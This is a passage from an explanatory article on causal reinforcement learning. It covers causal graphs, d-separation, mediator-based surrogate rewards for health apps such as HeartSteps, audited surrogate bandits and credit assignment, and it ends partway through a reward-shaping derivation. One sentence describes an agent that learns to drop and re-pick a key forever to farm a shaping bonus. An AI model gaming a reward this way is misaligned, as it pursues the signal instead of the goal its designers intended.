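# Causal Graphs in Reinforcement Learning: Reward Design, Policy-Space Reduction and State Abstraction

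## What does a causal graph add to a reinforcement learning problem?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from the rewards that follow them. A causal graph is a diagram of the variables in a system, with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second. Causal reinforcement learning combines the two. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the name for any RL method that uses extra assumptions or prior knowledge about the mechanisms that connect actions to their consequences.

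Causal graphs are often added to reinforcement learning problems because data is scarce. An RL program usually learns by trial and error, which works well when it can play millions of rounds in a simulator. A health app that sends someone two messages a day gathers data much more slowly. If its designers already know that the messages cannot change the weather, the program should not have to spend weeks learning that. A causal graph records such knowledge in a form that an algorithm can use.

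### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

A reinforcement learning problem has an agent (the learning program) and an environment (everything it acts on). At each decision time $t$, the agent observes a state $S_t$, chooses an action $A_t$ and receives a reward $R_t$, and the environment moves to a new state $S_{t+1}$. In a walking app, the state might include the time of day and the user's recent step count. The action is to send a prompt or not, and the reward could be a motivation score that the user reports in the evening. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains this standard vocabulary in detail.

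A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given what the agent has observed. Its value function is the total reward it can expect from a given starting state:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \text{average of } \left(R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots\right) \text{ when the agent starts in } s \text{ and follows } \pi$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. The function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ gives the expected total discounted reward when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The best policy is the one with the highest value. The agent does not know at the start how the environment responds, so it has to use some of its actions to find out. Regret measures the reward lost while learning, and is the expected total reward of the best policy minus that of the learning agent over the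 same period.

Many RL algorithms assume one of two kinds of environment. In a contextual bandit every decision stands alone: the agent sees some context, acts and collects a reward, and its action has no influence on the next context. In a Markov decision process (MDP) the action does influence the next state, but the current state and action carry everything about the past that matters for the next reward and the next state. (A partially observable MDP is the same thing with the state hidden behind noisy observations.)

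### Equations, arrows and interventions

A small example will carry most of the causal ideas. Suppose a walking app sometimes sends a prompt. The prompt affects whether the user takes a short walk, the walk affects the user's motivation that day, and stress affects both the walk and the motivation. The causal graph has four arrows:

prompt → walk, walk → motivation, stress → walk, stress → motivation.

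Formally this is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), meaning that nobody can follow the arrows round in a circle. Behind the graph stands a structural causal model (SCM), a set of equations that produce each variable from its direct causes and a noise term. The graph records only which variables enter which equation. Here is one SCM that fits it, with invented numbers and with every variable except motivation equal to 0 or 1:

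- prompt: a fair coin toss
- stress: a second, separate fair coin toss
- walk: 1 if the app sent a prompt or the user is not stressed, otherwise 0
- motivation: 2 + 3 × walk − 2 × stress

Relaxed users walk with or without a prompt, and stressed users walk only when they get one. Walking is a mediator because it lies on a causal path from the prompt to motivation. Stress is a confounder because it affects both walking and motivation, so the two would correlate even if walking had no effect on motivation.

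An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable from outside. To compute do(walk = 1), we replace the equation for the walk with "walk = 1" and leave the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into the walk. Half the users are stressed, so average motivation under do(walk = 1) is 4, halfway between 5 and 3. Under do(walk = 0) it is 1, halfway between 2 and 0. Walking therefore raises motivation by 3.

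Somebody who merely looks at the app's records gets a different answer. Only a third of the people who walked were stressed, so their average motivation is about 4.33. Everyone who did not walk was stressed, and their average is 0. The records suggest an effect of 4.33, nearly half as much again as the true one. Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form of the discrepancy. Leaving out the state for brevity, with $u$ for the confounder, $a$ for the action and $R$ for the reward, it is

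$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid a] = \sum_u \mathbb{E}[R \mid a,u]\,P(u \mid a), \qquad \mathbb{E}[R \mid do(a)] = \sum_u \mathbb{E}[R \mid a,u]\,P(u).$$

The two expressions differ only in their weights. Seeing the action is evidence about the confounder, and setting the action is not.

In RL, a policy is an intervention. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines adopting a policy as replacing the equation that previously produced the action (a doctor's habits, say, or an older version of the app) with the policy. A policy's value is therefore always an interventional, or "do", quantity. An agent that experiments for itself samples that quantity directly, because its own choices remove the arrows into the action, but an agent that learns from someone else's records may not.

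### Reading independences off the graph

A graph without any numbers already implies that certain variables are statistically independent, and the rule for finding these independences is d-separation. Take any path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Each variable in the middle of the path sits in one of three patterns:

- a chain, as in prompt → walk → motivation
- a fork, as in walk ← stress → motivation
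- a collider, as in prompt → walk ← stress, where two arrows meet

Conditioning on a set of variables $Z$ means comparing only cases that have the same values for those variables. The set blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in $Z$, or a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants is in $Z$. If $Z$ blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given $Z$ in every distribution compatible with the graph.

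The walking app's graph implies two independences. First, prompt and stress are unconditionally independent because a collider blocks each path between them. The collider is the walk in prompt → walk ← stress, and motivation in prompt → walk → motivation ← stress. Second, prompt and motivation are independent given both walk and stress. Conditioning on the walk blocks the chain prompt → walk → motivation, and conditioning on stress blocks the remaining path, prompt → walk ← stress → motivation.

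The walk alone is not enough because it is a collider on that last path, and conditioning on a collider opens the path. Across all users, half of those with a prompt are stressed, and so are half of those without one. Among users who walked, half of those with a prompt are stressed but none of those without one are, because a stressed person without a prompt stays at home. Prompt and stress are therefore associated within this group, although neither affects the other.

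An analyst who missed this could wrongly conclude that prompts do harm, because among walkers motivation averages 4 with a prompt and 5 without. Across all users, it averages 4 with a prompt and 2.5 without. A coin toss decided who got a prompt, so the gain of 1.5 is the true effect. The common habit of controlling for every measured variable gives the wrong answer here, and an analyst needs to know the direction of the graph's arrows to see why.

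### The MDP as a causal graph

An MDP is a causal graph too, one whose arrows repeat at every time step. For a policy that depends only on the current state, the arrows are $S_t \to A_t$, $S_t \to R_t$, $A_t \to R_t$, $S_t \to S_{t+1}$ and $A_t \to S_{t+1}$. Every path from before time $t$ to the next state passes through $S_t$ and leaves it along an outgoing arrow. Conditioning on $S_t$ and $A_t therefore blocks all of these paths, which is the Markov property.

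The Markov property comes entirely from missing arrows, such as one from $S_{t-1}$ straight to $S_{t+1}$. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that an arrow only allows for a direct effect, which may be zero, so a graph's assumptions lie in its missing arrows, which rule out direct effects. If one also deletes $A_t \to S_{t+1}$, the agent's choices no longer affect later states, as in a contextual bandit.

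In a general causal graph over a history, the past need not affect the future only through the current state, as it does in an MDP. One example is the version of HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages physical activity, described in *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2024). The app decides five times a day whether to suggest some activity, and the reward, the user's commitment to being active, arrives once, at the end of the day. The number of steps in the 30 minutes after each suggestion is a mediator. The morning's steps have a direct arrow to the evening's reward, so whatever the app measures around the fifth decision cannot block the path from the morning suggestion through the morning steps to that reward. The raw variables measured at that decision are therefore not a Markov state. Gazi and colleagues note that a designer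 can always restore the Markov property by using the entire history as the state, but such a state may be too large to use.

An MDP also leaves the inside of the state unspecified. The state is a single node, and any part of it may affect any part of the next one. A factored graph splits the node into individual variables and records which of them affect which, so it assumes more. The difference in what there is to learn can be enormous. Take a state of ten yes-or-no variables and an action with two options:

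| Description | What the agent must learn to predict the next state |
|---|---|
| Graph over the full history, no earlier-to-later arrow ruled out | A separate prediction for each possible history: after five steps, about $3.6 \times 10^{16}$ of them |
| MDP | 2,048 state-action pairs, each with its own distribution over 1,024 next states: about 2.1 million numbers |
| Factored graph, three direct causes per variable (the action may be one) | Ten small tables of eight entries: 80 numbers |

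Data that satisfy the Markov property can still mislead an agent about the effects of its actions, however much data it has. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an inventory problem in which an unrecorded operating error affects both the manager's orders and the day's profit. In the manager's records, every combination of stock level and order earns 0.1 a day on average, so all orders look equally good. An agent that sets the orders itself can earn 0.82 a day with the right rule. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted totals are 1 and 8.2. The manager's records and the data from the agent's own interventions both satisfy the Markov property, but they describe different MDPs, and only the one from interventions is a guide to action.

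### Four assumptions and how they fail

Reasoning from a graph to data, or from data to a graph, requires assumptions about how the two correspond. Four such assumptions recur throughout causal RL.

The causal Markov condition holds that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its direct causes. It licenses the small tables of the factored graph, because it lets one write the joint distribution as a product with one factor per variable:

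$$P(V_1,\dots,V_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(V_i \mid \text{direct causes of } V_i)$$

It fails if somebody draws the walking app's graph as prompt → walk → motivation and leaves out stress. That graph implies that prompt and motivation are independent among people who walk, but in the example they are dependent.

Causal sufficiency is the assumption that every common cause of the measured variables is also measured. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic where this assumption fails. Physicians give a treatment only to the oldest patients, and the records omit age. None of the patients who get the treatment recover, though 40% of all patients would if everyone received it. Deng and colleagues point out that omitting a common cause also breaks the Markov property, and that adding the missing variable to the graph as a hidden node restores it.

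Faithfulness, the converse of the Markov condition, requires that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. D-separation does not guarantee this, because two variables with an open path between them are dependent in some compatible distributions but not necessarily in all. Faithfulness would fail, for example, if two effects cancelled. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) designs the algorithm for ADAPT, a nine-month trial of activity suggestions, around a graph in which a suggestion can improve how people feel about exercise but can also burden them and make the app seem less useful. If benefit and burden cancelled in some later week, suggestions would appear to have no effect on that week's outcome.

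Positivity requires that every action whose effect one wants to estimate has some chance of occurring in every relevant situation. It fails in ADAPT whenever a participant switches the suggestions off, because "no suggestion" is then the only action possible. At all other times, Liu and colleagues' algorithm ensures positivity by keeping the probability of each action at or above 0.1.

Some of these assumptions are much easier to check than others. An analyst can check positivity largely by counting which actions occurred where. The Markov condition implies specific independences that an analyst can test against data, and the comparison among walkers contradicts the graph without stress in this way. Causal sufficiency is much harder to check, because the measured variables alone can rarely rule out every unmeasured cause. Faithfulness is also hard to check, because it fails when an effect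 leaves no trace in the data. Someone who knows the domain usually has to vouch for these last two. Not every method needs all four assumptions. Faithfulness matters mainly for learning a graph from data, so a designer who gets the graph from an expert can often do without it.

### What a right graph saves and a wrong one costs

Gazi and colleagues describe using causal knowledge as a tradeoff between bias and variance. It leaves the designer less to estimate, which lowers variance, but it can introduce bias if the knowledge is wrong.

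A simple regression makes the terms of the trade visible. If an agent predicts rewards with a linear model that has $p$ coefficients, and fits it to $n$ observations with noise variance $\sigma^2$, its average squared error from estimation is about $\sigma^2 p/n$. Suppose a graph justifies dropping all but $q$ of the coefficients. The error falls to $\sigma^2 q/n$. If the graph is wrong there is an extra term $b^2$, the squared bias, which no amount of data removes. The smaller model is still the better one as long as

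$$n < \frac{\sigma^2 (p-q)}{b^2}.$$

With $p = 100$, $q = 10$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, the threshold is 1,000 observations. A participant in ADAPT faces at most 12 decisions a week for 36 weeks, or 432 in all. With numbers like these, a somewhat wrong graph would beat no graph for the whole of the trial, and would lose to it in a system that ran for years. (This is a toy calculation. Rewards in ADAPT are weekly, and successive observations of one person are not independent.)

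The effect of an error in the graph depends on the kind of error. A superfluous arrow gives the agent more to learn than necessary, but data can correct it. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that a neural network with one false input will learn a weight near zero for that input after enough interventions on it. Until then, estimates are less precise. In a test in *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026), the range for a causal effect is 0.01 to 0.41 with the correct graph, −0.23 to 0.59 with one false arrow, and −0.35 to 0.67 with two. The wider ranges are still valid because they contain the correct one, but they also include zero, so a decision-maker could no longer tell whether the treatment helps or harms.

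A missing arrow is more dangerous than an extra one because it falsely claims that there is no effect, and more data will only increase the agent's confidence in the wrong answer. This happens in the walking app example when stress is left out. A reversed arrow combines both errors, since it omits the true arrow and adds a false one.

Evidence that causal graphs help in practice is still limited. *Causal Bayesian Optimization* (Huang, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared seven causal methods with a non-causal baseline on thirteen datasets in a neighbouring field, where the task is to find the best setting of an expensive process in few trials. No method was best in every case, and non-causal search remained competitive in several settings even though the methods that needed a graph normally received the correct one. The rankings changed substantially when the experimenters corrupted the graph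 or left out variables. In RL itself, Gazi and colleagues knew of no real-world deployment of an online algorithm that explicitly used a causal graph to learn faster. Liu and colleagues scheduled ADAPT to begin in fall 2026.

A designer can use a causal graph in three ways. When designing the reward, they can use it to identify the variables through which an action affects the outcome. They can also use it to reduce the set of possible policies, by ruling out actions and observations that make no difference. Finally, they can use it to define the state, by working out how much of the past the agent has to remember.

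## When can a mediator replace a noisy reward?

A prompt from a walking app can get someone to walk within minutes. The reward, their motivation score, arrives in the evening, and by then it also reflects their work, their sleep and the weather. An agent that learns from the score has to find the prompt's small effect among those other influences. It could learn faster from the walk, but the designer wants motivated users, and more walking only helps if it increases motivation. Mediator-based reward design is a compromise that uses the motivation predicted from the walk as the agent's reward.

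### From clinical trials to reward design

Medical statisticians had this problem long before RL researchers did. A trial of a diet might have to run for decades before enough participants develop heart disease, so researchers measure something earlier, such as a metabolic marker, and hope that it can stand in for the disease. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out criteria for when such a surrogate endpoint is legitimate. The central requirement is that, once one knows the surrogate, the treatment carries no further information about the outcome. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, state a version that also conditions on what the researchers knew about each patient before treatment. With context $S$, action $A$, mediators $M$ and reward $R$, it is

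$$R \perp A \mid S, M,$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". This is the surrogacy condition, and everything that follows depends on it.

Susan Athey and co-authors built a method called the surrogate index on the surrogacy condition. Suppose a job-training experiment has run for one year and the researchers want to know its effect on earnings after ten years. They take older records that contain both early and late outcomes, and fit a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early ones and from personal characteristics. Then they apply the formula to everyone in the experiment. The difference in average prediction between the trained and the untrained is their estimate of the ten-year effect. Margueritte and colleagues explain that, besides surrogacy, the method requires that treatment be as good as random given the context and that the early outcomes predict the late one in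 the same way in both datasets.

The surrogate index estimates an outcome that has not yet been observed. In many RL problems, the reward is observed but noisy. Zou, Xu, Gao and Murphy addressed that case in "Causal Directed Acyclic Graph-Informed Reward Design", a paper for a 2025 conference on reinforcement learning and decision making. *Mediator-Based Reward Design in Online Contextual Bandit*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), develops the theory for contextual bandits. Domain experts draw the causal graph, and the designer builds the surrogate reward from the mediators between action and reward.

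### Why the surrogate has the same average and less noise

The surrogate reward is the expected reward given the context and the mediators:

$$\tilde R = h(S,M) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid S, M].$$

The action does not appear in $h$. It can influence the surrogate only by changing $M$.

To see that the surrogate is unbiased, take its average for a given context and action. Surrogacy allows us to add $A$ to the inner condition without changing anything, and averaging over the mediators then gives the ordinary expected reward:

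$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R \mid S,A] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[R \mid S,A,M] \,\big|\, S,A\big] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid S,A].$$

Every action therefore has the same expected value under either reward, and the best policy is the same. The law of total variance splits the noise in the original reward into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R \mid S,A) = \mathrm{Var}(\tilde R \mid S,A) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid S,M) \,\big|\, S,A\big].$$

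The last term is the noise that enters after the mediator, such as a bad night's sleep that affects the motivation score but is unrelated to the walk. An agent that learns from $\tilde R$ is not exposed to this noise.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The action $A$ is 1 if the app sends a prompt and 0 otherwise, and

- $M = 0.2A$ + noise with variance 1
- $R = M$ + further noise with variance 9.

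The surrogate is simply $M$. A prompt raises both rewards by 0.2 on average, but for a fixed action the original reward has variance 10 and the surrogate has variance 1. A standard formula says how many observations of each action an analyst needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With the original reward this comes to about 3,900 observations per action, and with the surrogate about 390.

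That is a big difference for a health app. HeartSteps V1, the first trial of the activity app HeartSteps, lasted 42 days and had 37 adult participants, as *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* reports, and the app randomised suggestions up to five times a day. That makes at most 7,770 decisions. An effect like the one in the example would need slightly more than the whole trial with the original reward, and the data of about four participants with the surrogate. (Real observations of one person are not independent, so the true requirements would be different.)

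How much the surrogate helps depends on where the noise enters. If we swap the two variances, so that the walk is erratic and motivation follows it closely, the surrogate has variance 9 and still needs about 3,500 observations per action. Xu (2024), in *Designing a Multi-agent RL Algorithm for Improving Post-HCT Medication Adherence*, makes the same point for a class of MDPs. The surrogate removes exactly the variance of the noise between mediator and reward, so the reduction is large only when that noise is much larger than the noise in the mediators.

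### A direct effect can reverse the decision

Now suppose that prompts also annoy people. They still increase walking by 0.2, but they lower motivation directly by 0.3:

$$R = M - 0.3A + \text{noise}.$$

The total effect of a prompt is now −0.1, so the app should not send prompts. A designer who does not know about the annoyance fits $h$ by regressing motivation on walking. If a coin toss decided who got prompts in the data, the slope is about 0.985, and a prompt raises the surrogate by about 0.197 on average. The agent therefore learns to send a prompt every time, and it learns this quickly because the surrogate has little noise.

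Clinical statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is correlated with better outcomes, yet still does harm. A direct effect does not always lead to the wrong action. If the annoyance subtracted only 0.1, the true effect would be +0.1, and choosing actions by the surrogate would overestimate the benefit but still give the right action.

Adding the action to the regression, so that the surrogate becomes $\mathbb{E}[R \mid S,A,M]$, removes the bias but also the benefit. In the example, a least-squares regression of motivation on walking and prompts gives an estimated total effect exactly equal to the raw difference in average motivation between the two groups, noise included. The tenfold saving comes from assuming that the direct effect is zero, so it is lost when the agent has to estimate that effect from the noisy reward.

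A better repair is to measure annoyance too and treat it as a second mediator, but additional measurements require money or patience. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) treats the choice of outcomes to measure as a problem on the causal graph and gives an exact algorithm for it. It assumes that measuring an upstream variable can substitute for measuring the variables downstream of it. For learning about actions, that substitution is safe only if the action has no other route to the downstream variables, a condition that fails here.

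### Capturing every causal path is not enough

According to the abstract of *Mediator-Based Reward Design in Online Contextual Bandit*, a mediator provides an unbiased, less noisy surrogate for the reward if it "fully captures all causal pathways" from action to reward. Taken literally, this condition is too weak, because surrogacy can fail even when the action affects the reward only through the mediator.

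For example, if the walking app does not record stress, which is a confounder, each person's surrogate reward is the average motivation of their group, which is 4.33 for walkers and 0 for non-walkers. Everyone who gets a prompt walks, so their average surrogate reward is 4.33. Half of the others walk, so their average is 2.17. The estimated effect of a prompt is therefore 2.17, but the true effect is 1.5.

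The error arises because the walk is a collider between the prompt and stress. The prompt and motivation are therefore dependent given the walk, but surrogacy requires them to be independent given the walk.

In that example the surrogate at least has the right sign. A different common cause can reverse it. Suppose that on some days people have errands to run on foot, which makes them walk more and leaves them less motivated. Let $U$ be the errands, with variance 0.5, and let

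$$M = 0.2A + U + \text{noise of variance } 0.5, \qquad R = M - 3U + \text{noise}.$$

Prompts affect motivation only through walking, and their true effect is +0.2. But people tend to walk more on days with errands, when their motivation tends to be lower, so the regression of motivation on walking has a slope of about −0.5. The surrogate therefore decreases as walking increases, which gives prompts an estimated effect of about −0.1.

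Randomising the prompts does not help because, as Margueritte and colleagues point out, an experiment on the treatment removes confounding between treatment and outcome but not between surrogate and outcome. Recording the common cause and including it in the context does help. With stress in the context, the surrogate in the walking app gives the correct effect of 1.5. The designer therefore needs the experts who draw the graph to be confident that the action affects the reward only through the mediators, and that no unrecorded variable affects both the mediators and the reward.

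Margueritte and colleagues add a third difficult case, in which the true mediator is hidden and the researcher sees only a proxy for it, such as a step counter that misses some steps. If the proxy adds error with variance 1 to $M$ in the original example, the best prediction of motivation is about half the recorded value, and the prompt's effect on the surrogate is half its true effect, or 0.1. An agent choosing only between prompt and silence would still choose correctly, with about 780 observations per action. If a known penalty of 0.15 were subtracted from the reward for each prompt, the agent would wrongly stay silent.

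A designer can, in principle, test surrogacy from data, because the condition involves only variables that the agent records. The test is to regress the reward on context, mediators and action, and check whether the action still predicts the reward. This requires a lot of data. Detecting the direct effect of −0.3 takes about 1,600 observations per action, four times as many as the agent needs to become confident in the surrogate's wrong answer. The test also does not reveal why surrogacy failed. In the errands example, the regression would show a direct effect of +0.3 that does not exist, and a designer who searched for a missing pathway would miss the actual problem.

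### Learning the surrogate while acting

The examples so far have taken $h$ as known, but usually nobody knows in advance how much motivation a walk is worth. *Mediator-Based Reward Design in Online Contextual Bandit* therefore introduces an online reward-design agent, which learns the surrogate during deployment while a bandit algorithm chooses the actions. The paper shows that this can improve the bandit algorithm's regret guarantee.

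It may seem odd that this works, since the reward-design agent has to learn from the same noisy rewards. The reason is that $h$ is easier to learn than the effect of the action. Every decision provides information about the link from walking to motivation, whichever action the agent took, and walking varies a great deal for reasons unrelated to prompts. After 390 observations per action in the original example, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.11. This hardly matters, because the slope only multiplies a small difference in walking. The standard error of the estimated effect rises from 0.071 with a known slope to 0.074 with a learned one. With the original reward it would be 0.226. (Very early on the slope can be badly wrong, and may even have the wrong sign, so a designer with older data would do well to start from that.)

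Regret improves less than sample size does. Xu cites an algorithm whose regret bound scales with the square root of the variance. In the example, this square root falls from 3.16 to 1, so the bound shrinks about threefold.

*Mediator-Based Reward Design in Online Contextual Bandit* also finds an improvement without surrogacy, provided that the total horizon is short relative to the error that the violation causes. A rough calculation shows why. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the original reward, $\sigma_h$ that of the surrogate, and $\varepsilon$ the average reward lost per decision because the surrogate prefers the wrong action in some situations. Ignoring constants, regret over $T$ decisions is about

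$$\sigma\sqrt{T} \ \text{ with the original reward}, \qquad \sigma_h\sqrt{T} + \varepsilon T \ \text{ with the surrogate}.$$

The agent does better with the surrogate than with the original reward as long as $T < (\sigma-\sigma_h)^2/\varepsilon^2$. With the variances of the example and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is about 1,900 decisions, nine times as many as one participant in HeartSteps V1 could have faced. Past that point, the agent would do better with the original reward.

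This argument compares guarantees for hard cases and assumes that the surrogate is right in most situations. That assumption fails in the example with annoying prompts, where the surrogate is wrong every time and is not useful at any horizon, however short. With fewer than 200 observations per action, its estimate of the effect has a lower mean squared error than the estimate from the original reward, but it usually has the wrong sign, so the agent would do better choosing at random. A designer also cannot compute the threshold without knowing $\varepsilon$, and anyone who knew $\varepsilon$ could probably correct the surrogate.

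The ICML paper's experiments are simulations that use the HeartSteps V1 dataset, so they do not show how the method performs with live users. *Generator-Mediated Bandits* (2025) applies a similar algorithm to the same structure in apps where the action is a request to a language model and the mediator is the message the model writes. Its algorithm keeps the original reward but learns separate models of how requests affect messages and how messages affect the reward, and it can train the first on existing data. *Adaptively Exploiting d-Separators with Causal Bandits* also uses this structure, but does not require knowing beforehand whether the observed variables separate action from reward.

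### When the mediator matters later

In an MDP, unlike in a contextual bandit, the mediator may also affect later states. Xu shows that, for a single agent in a linear MDP, replacing the reward with the surrogate still leaves $Q^\pi$ unchanged for every policy $\pi$, because the surrogate has the same mean as the reward in every state and the replacement does not affect the state transitions.

This stops working when several agents each have their own mediator. Xu's application is ADAPTS-HCT, a trial for adolescents and young adults with blood cancer who have had a stem cell transplant. They have to take medication twice a day but take only about 60% of doses. One agent sends messages to the patient, a second to the care-partner (often a parent), and a third decides on a weekly game for the two to play together. The reward is medication adherence. Messages to the care-partner lower the care-partner's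 distress, which improves the relationship, which in time improves adherence.

Distress has no direct effect on current adherence, so if the care-partner agent's reward is the current adherence that distress accounts for, the reward is always zero and every policy looks equally good. To fix this, Xu adds to each agent's surrogate the discounted value of its mediator's effect on the other agents at the next step. Because distress is a single number and does harm only through the relationship, rewarding the care-partner agent with minus the distress score leads to the correct policy. The designer needs to know the sign of the effect but not its size.

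HeartSteps V2 and V3, the deployed versions that followed V1, similarly combined a mediator with a term for later effects. Gazi and colleagues report that the reward was the logarithm of the step count in the 30 minutes after a decision, plus an estimate of future value from the V1 data. That estimate pooled data from all V1 participants. It was probably biased, because people differ and change over time, but it had much less variance than any estimate the app could have learned from a single user. A causal graph can also help divide one late reward among several earlier actions, which is called reward redistribution. Liu and colleagues use the ADAPT graph to do this with mediators.

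### Paying to see the true outcome

A surrogate is most attractive when the true outcome is hard to observe, which is also when the surrogate's errors are hardest to notice. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) warns that surrogates from pre-trained models may be substantially biased because true reward data is typically unavailable. One response is to observe the true outcome sometimes and check the surrogate against it.

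Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, do this with an algorithm called the Audited Surrogate Bandit. In each round the agent sees the context, acts, and observes the surrogate for free. It then decides whether to pay for the true outcome $R$, which it can do $B$ times in $T$ rounds. Let $\rho$ be the probability with which it pays in a given round, and let $Q$ be 1 if it does pay and 0 if not. The agent learns from

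$$\Phi = h + \frac{Q}{\rho}\,(R - h),$$

where $h$ is its prediction of the outcome from the context, action and surrogate. Suppose that $h$ is 0.8, the true outcome is 0.6, and the agent pays a quarter of the time. Then $\Phi$ is 0.8 in three cases out of four. In the fourth it is $0.8 + 4 \times (-0.2) = 0$. The average is 0.6, which is correct although the prediction was wrong. This holds for any $h$, so the method does not need surrogacy.

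To decide when to pay, the agent uses two considerations. The first is whether the policies it is still comparing disagree about the action in this situation, since an outcome cannot help to choose between policies that would have done the same thing. The second is how uncertain the outcome remains after the agent has seen the surrogate. With $K$ actions and $N$ candidate policies, Lee and Kosorok prove that regret relative to the best of these policies is at most of order

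$$\sqrt{KT\log N}\,\left(1 + \sqrt{T/B}\right),$$

up to logarithmic factors. If the agent buys the outcome in 3% of rounds, the bracket is about 6.8, compared with 2 if it buys every outcome. They also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on $\sqrt{T/B}$, so no cleverer purchasing rule can avoid it in the worst case.

Seeing the surrogate before deciding whether to purchase the true outcome can nevertheless greatly reduce regret. Lee and Kosorok construct a two-action problem in which the surrogate gives no information about which action is better, but does show whether the true outcome would be informative in that round. An agent that sees the surrogate first can wait for an informative round to make a purchase, and its total expected regret is at most one half. An agent that must decide before seeing the surrogate can be forced to incur a regret of at least $T/(8B)$ over $T$ rounds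 with $B$ purchases, which is 125 for 100,000 rounds and 100 purchases.

In simulations with 8 actions, 256 policies and a 3% budget, the full algorithm had substantially lower regret than four simpler rules, including two that each dropped one of the considerations. Results on KuaiRec, a dataset of people watching short videos, were less clear-cut. The free surrogate was whether somebody watched for more than seven seconds, and the true outcome was the fraction of the video they watched. Using the surrogate to direct purchases helped most when the agent could buy 4–8% of outcomes. At 2%, the initial purchases used up most of the budget, and towards 24%, the agent had plenty of true outcomes with or without this guidance.

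The audit does not reduce variance as a mediator-based reward does. In the example with variances 1 and 9, $\Phi$ has variance $1 + 9/\rho$ even when $h$ is perfect. This equals the original reward's variance of 10 if the agent observes every outcome, and rises to 91 if it observes one in ten. A designer who already gets the true reward for free therefore gains nothing by auditing. The agent learns faster from the mediator-based reward if surrogacy holds, but the audit is safer when surrogacy might fail badly and outcomes are expensive.

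Lee and Kosorok assume that measuring an outcome has no effect on anything else. This is doubtful in a health app, where the measurement is often a survey and people get tired of surveys. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats the survey as an action with consequences. In its version of the HeartSteps problem, the agent first decides whether to ask how committed the user is to being active, and then whether to send a suggestion. Commitment is both the reward and part of the state. The survey reveals it exactly, but may make the user less engaged later.

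When the agent does not ask, it uses the expected reward given everything it has observed. It keeps a large set of possible histories of the user's commitment and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Later observations also change these weights. If a user is less engaged today than high commitment yesterday would predict, the histories with high commitment yesterday lose weight. An appendix gives a mediator-based reward for this setting and cites the surrogate index.

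Gao, Xu and colleagues argue that how long an agent should keep measuring depends on what is hidden. If only the reward is hidden, the agent eventually learns the average reward of each action and no longer needs surveys. If the hidden quantity is also part of the state, the agent may have to keep asking forever. Even with a perfect model of how commitment changes, it cannot predict a particular user's commitment on a particular day, and the best action may depend on it. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) uses the same HeartSteps problem as a test case for deep RL and confirms that the passive observations on a given day are not enough to identify the reward.

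## How can a causal graph share a delayed reward among earlier actions?

HeartSteps makes five decisions a day and gets one reward in the evening. Suppose it sent suggestions at the first, third and fourth decisions, and the evening score was 7. The score does not show which suggestions helped, or whether the user would have scored 7 anyway. Working out how much each action contributed to a later reward is the credit-assignment problem.

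An agent can solve this by crediting all five decisions with the full 7 and averaging over many days, until the influence of the other decisions cancels out. Until then, the other decisions add noise. If each decision contributes independently to the score with variance 1, the total has variance 5, so the agent needs about five times as many days as it would if it saw each contribution separately. Under the same assumptions, a simulated robot that acts 1,000 times before it gets a reward needs about 1,000 times as much data. Measuring a mediator after every decision would help, but in many problems the agent observes only the total.

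Discounting does not solve the problem either. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) points out that discounting gives actions close to the reward a stronger learning signal, whether or not they affected the outcome.

### Paying for progress

A designer can add small rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping, but this easily goes wrong. If an agent has to carry a key to a door and gets a bonus for picking up the key, it may learn to drop the key and pick it up again forever.

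Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that says how promising it is, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode with states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted bonuses add up to

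$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

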